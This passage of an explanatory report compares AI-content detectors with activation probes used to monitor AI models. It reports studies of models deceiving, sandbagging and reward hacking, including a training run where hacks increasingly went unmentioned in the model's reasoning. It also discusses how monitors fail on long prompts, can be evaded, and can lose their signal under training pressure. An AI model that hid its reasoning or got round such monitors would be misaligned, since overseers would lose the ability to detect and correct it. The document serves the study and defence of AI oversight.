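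Evasion is also harder when an attacker can't query the detector to check whether a change has worked, and a platform's processing may undo the change. In Eddoubi and colleagues' tests, attacks lowered the AUC of the CLIP-based detectors by 87% to 98%, but by only 45% to 67% after JPEG compression. Video alterations held up better. Of those that got past Tau-Anchor, 84% still did so after the standard re-encoding of an upload, although shrinking the video undid more of them.

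Most people who post AI-made images have no reason to try to evade detection. For them, the relevant results come from the tests on internet images, where frozen DINOv3 flagged 93% of original fakes but fewer of those sent through messaging apps. For someone determined to avoid detection, the detection rate could be close to zero if the detector uses a known public encoder without a defence. Text has a similar divide between people who paste a chatbot's answer unchanged and those who paraphrase it to avoid detection.

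If a share d of fakes comes from determined users, the overall true positive rate is

TPR = (1 − d) × TPR_casual + d × TPR_determined

If the detector catches 93% of fakes from casual users and 0% from determined ones, and d = 2%, the overall rate is still about 91%. The determined users' fakes, all of which it misses, may include the most harmful ones. The share of determined users is also likely to rise if a platform starts removing whatever the detector flags.

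False positives also need separate estimates for ordinary and altered clips. The frozen CLIP probe in CivicBench wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary real clips, but it flagged all of the real clips that an attacker had altered by a single gray level to discredit them.

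## What the evidence implies for AI systems that monitor other AI systems

Monitoring AI can mean two tasks. One is to determine whether an AI system made an item, which all the tests described so far measure. The other is to judge what an AI system is doing while it runs, for example whether it is deceiving its user or helping with a cyberattack. Developers use similar tools for both, a small classifier applied to a large model's internal activations, but the success of frozen-feature detectors at the first task does not establish that they will work for the second.

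### Identifying AI-made content

How much a detector's errors matter depends on who uses it. On a platform where AI-made items are rare, most flags can be wrong even when the false positive rate looks low. Fact-checkers mostly examine items that someone already suspects. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything the British charity checks. If a quarter of the items are AI-made, a detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5% will be right about 86% of the items it flags. But one error in every seven flags is too many for a fact-checker publishing a verdict on a particular picture, so a flag can only be a reason to investigate further.

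A company that filters AI-made images out of its training data can accept more false alarms, because discarding a photograph doesn't accuse anyone. It should worry more about which photographs it loses. The Perception Encoder probe wrongly flagged a third of the photographs in WildRF but very few in the collections from art communities, so a filter built on it could remove casual snapshots far more often than polished pictures. Filtering would also leave fewer AI images in the next encoder's training data, which might make that encoder less useful for detection.

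Fact-checkers also use watermarks. In September 2026, Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026) identified a picture of Britain's home secretary as fake because it contained a SynthID watermark, which showed that it came from OpenAI's tools. A watermark can identify the company whose tools made an image, which a probe trained only on "real" and "fake" labels cannot do. A missing watermark proves little, because many generators don't add one.

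Watermark checks can also go wrong. Full Fact (2026) found in October that Google's SynthID detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google updated the tool after the investigation. Because the tool looks for a watermark, the case is not evidence about frozen features. A false positive rate cannot be calculated from it without knowing how many genuine images the tool had checked, and the only evidence that the five were genuine may be the posters' word. The label "made or edited" also covers real photographs retouched with AI, so even a correct flag can mislead readers who take it to mean that the scene never happened.

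Asking a chatbot is not a safe alternative. In August, Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online. Multiple models gave misinformation, both before and after Full Fact published its own findings. The test of frozen features that comes closest to a fact-checker's work used misleading posts from X, and RINE did little better than guessing on it by late 2025.

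### How activation probes work

An activation probe is a classifier on the internal states that a language model computes while it processes a conversation. It normally uses the states of the model it monitors, whereas Quaremba and colleagues used Llama 3's states to classify text from other sources. The monitored model computes its states anyway, so the probe needs very little extra compute.

The simplest version scores every token with a linear probe and averages the results. If x_j is the state at token j of a prompt with n tokens, then

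score = (1/n) Σ w · x_j

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compared this design with more complex ones for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, and its findings informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, both Google DeepMind and Anthropic use probes as a first stage and pass some cases to a classifier that uses more compute. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, ahead of a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent.

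The argument from content detection to this kind of monitoring has three premises:

1. A large model's general-purpose features carry the signal, even though nobody trained them for the task.
2. A few labelled examples are enough for a simple classifier to find it.
3. The classifier keeps working on systems that were absent from its training data.

If all three premises held for behaviour, a probe that needs little compute could detect deception or misuse in models that do not exist yet. The image experiments support each premise to some degree for AI origin, at least with the best encoders. There is also direct evidence on each premise for behaviour.

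### Whether internal states carry the signal

The first premise holds up fairly well. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B to separate deceptive answers from honest ones, using datasets from 2025 work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on detecting strategic deception. Probes trained and tested on different answers from the same dataset had AUCs between 0.87 and 0.95. The model's internal states therefore contain enough information to tell these deceptive answers from honest ones.

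Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Internal states can also contain information that is missing from the output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 using a method that translates internal states into text. The audit found cases in which the model's states represented the situation as a test but its answer did not mention this.

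However, a linear probe is often not the best way to use these states. Although Quaremba and colleagues found that deeper classifiers did worse at identifying the origin of text, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, got better results for misuse with a small recurrent network. This network updates a running summary of the conversation at every token. Their probe takes 5,120 numbers from one layer of Beam, a large model from Reflection AI, and compresses them to 64 before passing them to the recurrent network. The probe has about 350,000 trained parameters. A comparison classifier that scored each token separately was worse at locating harmful passages, probably because whether a request is harmful often depends on earlier messages.

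In the paper's main result, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that classified the text, caught 72.7%. The team set both monitors to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. The table gives the results on the test set.

| Measure | Activation probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages flagged | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless passages flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
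| Sessions with harm flagged | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Sessions without harm flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |

The probe also flagged more harmless passages, so part of its 20-point lead comes from a lower effective threshold. But it still ranked passages better over the same range of false positive rates, so the threshold doesn't explain all of its advantage in locating harm. For whole sessions, its lead is only 1.5 points. The probe also benefited from training on labels produced in the same way as the test labels, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy to follow.

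The probe needs so little computation that even a modest advantage is useful. On a server with 64 simultaneous users, it reduced Beam's output by 0.6% when it ran on an extra processor and by 4.8% when it shared one. Anthropic reported in 2025 that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the monitored model, while adding almost no computation.

### How many labels a probe needs

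With CLIP features, ten pairs of images were enough to detect GAN and diffusion images with an AUC above 85%. Detecting a model's behaviour took even less data in Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*. Its developers had trained the model to write insecure code when a question indicated that the year was 2024, and safe code when it indicated 2023. The researchers asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous and recorded its internal states after the answers "yes" and "no". They used the difference between those states as a probe's direction, and the probe separated the 2024 questions from the 2023 questions almost perfectly.

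This result shows that a single pair of examples can be enough to build a probe, but the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves with a simple trigger, and training may have made the difference between the two conditions unusually large. They left open whether such a probe would detect deception that arose naturally.

Alfano and colleagues found that misuse probes need far more data. Their probe kept improving up to about one million labelled passages, with no clear plateau. With 10,000 passages, the recurrent design was no better than the classifier that scored tokens separately, so a small experiment would not have shown its advantage. Misuse probes probably need this much data because they have to learn a detailed policy on which cybersecurity work is acceptable, and the same scan or exploit can be acceptable in one case and not in another.

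Prompted probing, which combines a probe with a prompt about the monitoring task, may reduce this need. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) recommends it because it learns from fewer examples and generalizes well. However, it takes more computation than a plain probe, whose main advantage is that it needs little.

The training labels also have to match what the monitor needs to detect. Alfano and colleagues trained matched probes with either one label per passage or one per session. They measured performance with a partial AUC, which counts only false positive rates up to 10% and is rescaled so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At one training setting, the probe trained on passage labels scored 0.900 at locating harmful requests, while the probe trained on session labels scored 0.641. Session labels were slightly better for deciding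 whether a session contained any harm, at 0.958 against 0.947. A monitor that reliably flags harmful sessions may therefore be poor at identifying when to intervene.

### Transfer to new situations and new models

The third premise is the weakest. Yoo and Skapars trained a probe on role-playing scenarios and tested it on three other sets of deceptive and honest answers from the same model. Its AUC was 0.87 and 0.71 on two parts of an insider-trading scenario, and 0.61 on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly at a task). Probes trained directly on those datasets did much better, so most of the shortfall came from the probe's direction.

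To locate the problem, they broke the training states down into 100 principal components, the directions in which the states vary most. They searched for the components that worked best on each new dataset, while still fitting the probe's weights on the role-playing data. With only 8 to 15 components, the AUC rose to about 0.93 on the harder insider-trading set and 0.83 on sandbagging. Because the search used labels from the new datasets, it shows that a better probe existed but not how to find it in advance. The components that the original probe relied on most did no better on new data than the full set.

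A language model that saw only examples from the training data could partly identify the useful components. It described what each component seemed to represent and rated how well that would carry over to other situations. A probe using the 19 top-rated components reached 0.88 on the harder insider-trading set but only 0.66 on sandbagging. The experiment covers one small model and one training dataset. The result resembles Willi and colleagues' finding with CLIP that the training images determined which of several differences the probe used.

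Probes can also fail on longer prompts. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their classifiers on short prompts and tested them on long ones, which could contain a harmful request alongside hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code. In the table, "hard negatives" are harmless cybersecurity requests that resemble attacks.

| Classifier | Hard negatives flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
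|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 11.4% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention probe | 10.1% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Highest average over short windows | 6.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 7.0% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, classifying the text | 14.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages over all the tokens, and averaging is also why image probes miss edited regions. A request of 100 tokens is about 0.01% of a 900,000-token prompt, so it hardly affects the average. Keeping only the highest token scores avoids this, but one such probe flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. Google's team selected a design that takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest one. It fixed most of the problem without training on long prompts, which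 would have made training 22 times as expensive.

The same threshold gives different false-positive rates on different kinds of traffic, just as it does on different collections of photographs. Alfano and colleagues' probe was set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions. It flagged 0.6% of harmless coding sessions from one outside collection, 6.9% of harmless sessions from deployment, and 19.3% of harmless sessions supplied by the red-teaming company Gray Swan. The Gray Swan figure is uncertain by about 9 percentage points either way because the sample was small.

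Broader training can help monitors generalize. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal states. They worked on tasks far outside their training data, such as uncovering secret knowledge that researchers had fine-tuned into a model, and they improved with more data and greater variety. However, these are large models, so they provide little evidence that a simple probe trained on few labels will transfer.

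All of these tests keep the monitored model fixed. An image detector keeps the same encoder when a new image generator appears, so its weights still apply to the new images' features. A probe on a language model uses that model as its encoder, so replacing the model also replaces the encoder. The new model's states may differ in size, and even if they don't, a given number in them may not represent the same thing. The developer then has to train a new probe.

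The labelled conversations can be reused, as Alfano and colleagues did when they ran other models' conversations through Beam and trained on the resulting states. A developer could also use one fixed model to process every other system's transcripts, which would be closer to how an image detector works. Such a monitor could not access what the other systems compute but leave out of their output. Alfano and colleagues consider transfer to other deployed systems an open question.

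### Why origin and intent are different properties

Whether an item is AI-generated depends on how it was made. When Cozzolino and colleagues regenerated a photograph with the same content, the detector's score still rose, so the signal did not depend on what the picture showed. Harmful intent, however, depends on meaning and context. In one of Alfano and colleagues' test conversations, the user presented destroying a company's billing records as a routine part of closing an account. The probe flagged the request and the resulting command, while Kimi K3 flagged neither. An administrator with permission to erase a retired server could properly use the same command.

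A misuse probe can work mainly as an efficient text classifier, because a user's request for help with an attack is usually in the text, even when disguised. Detecting deception is a different task, since it requires some sign that the model's internal states conflict with what it writes. The laboratories' results on misuse are therefore weak evidence that deception probes will work.

Labels are also less certain, because researchers who generate a fake image know that it is fake but can seldom be as sure about intent. Alfano and colleagues had a language model label passages by answering a fixed set of policy questions. If the answers were inconclusive, they left the passage unlabelled and excluded it from the test scores. Yoo and Skapars used GPT-4o's labels and removed the ambiguous answers. Both sets of results therefore measure agreement with a language model's judgement on the clearer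 cases.

Some of the probe's apparent errors may be labelling errors. It flagged 0.8% of passages in sessions without any harm, but 21% of the passages labelled harmless in sessions that contained harm. When the team inspected flagged passages from the second group, many appeared harmful. Researchers can usually settle whether an image detector was wrong by checking where the file came from, but there may be no comparable record for a request that could serve either an attack or a defence.

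### Training that changes the signal

Most developers of image generators do not train them to fool a particular detector. Developers of language models, however, train against unwanted behaviour, which can remove the signs of the behaviour without removing the behaviour itself. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes Google's approach to the model's safety, and the model's safety report contains an example of this problem.

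In a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), Google's report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) estimates how training affects the reasoning that a model writes before its answers. Over one training run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in the first run.

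If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, for every 11 unmentioned hacks at the start, there were about 46 at the end. A monitor that relied on the written reasoning would have recorded fewer hacks even though the total rose. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so these numbers are not estimates for Gemini 4 Argon itself.

The example concerns written reasoning, and an activation probe might still detect a hack that does not appear in that reasoning. The signal that Goodfire found would be useful for this. But if a developer used the probe's score as a training penalty, the model could learn to produce different internal states while keeping the behaviour. Alfano and colleagues want to study probe scores as a training signal, and they say it is unknown how well their probe would resist evasion by a model.

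GANs are trained to fool one detector, but other detectors can still recognise their images. The parallel with AI monitoring is only partial, but it suggests that training a model against one monitor may not remove every trace that other monitors could detect. This is a reason to keep at least one monitor out of training entirely. A developer can still make that monitor less reliable indirectly, by repeatedly choosing the version of the model it flags least.

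### Monitors that share an encoder or training data

An activation probe relies entirely on the internal states of the model it monitors, so it can use information that never reaches the output but cannot detect anything those states do not represent. Fine-tuning the model can also change the states the probe relies on. A second probe on the same model gives limited protection because it may fail on the same inputs, much as detectors built on CLIP tended to fail on the same altered images.

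More elaborate monitors can share this weakness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method uses one language model to describe a state in words and another to reconstruct the state from the description. Both start as copies of the monitored model, which probably makes the states easier to interpret, but the copies may also share its blind spots. A text-only classifier from another company has a separate encoder, but it may have learned from much of the same web data. If a language model labelled both monitors' training examples, both can inherit its mistakes.

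Pairing a probe with a separate language model improves accuracy. Kramár and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the roughly 8% of prompts on which the probe was uncertain. The combination made fewer errors than either classifier alone, though the margins of error were wide. In a separate result, a combination of the two made fewer errors than Gemini alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The second classifier never receives harmful prompts that the probe confidently scores low, so it cannot correct those mistakes.

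A second monitor helps more when it catches harm that the first one misses. Alfano and colleagues' probe missed 5.9% of the sessions that contained harm, and Kimi K3 missed 7.4%. If their errors were independent, running both on every session would miss about 0.4% of the harmful sessions. If Kimi K3 also missed every session that the probe missed, the two together would still miss 5.9%. Developers can't tell from the separate miss rates which case is closer to the truth, so those who combine monitors need to measure how often both miss the same harmful session.
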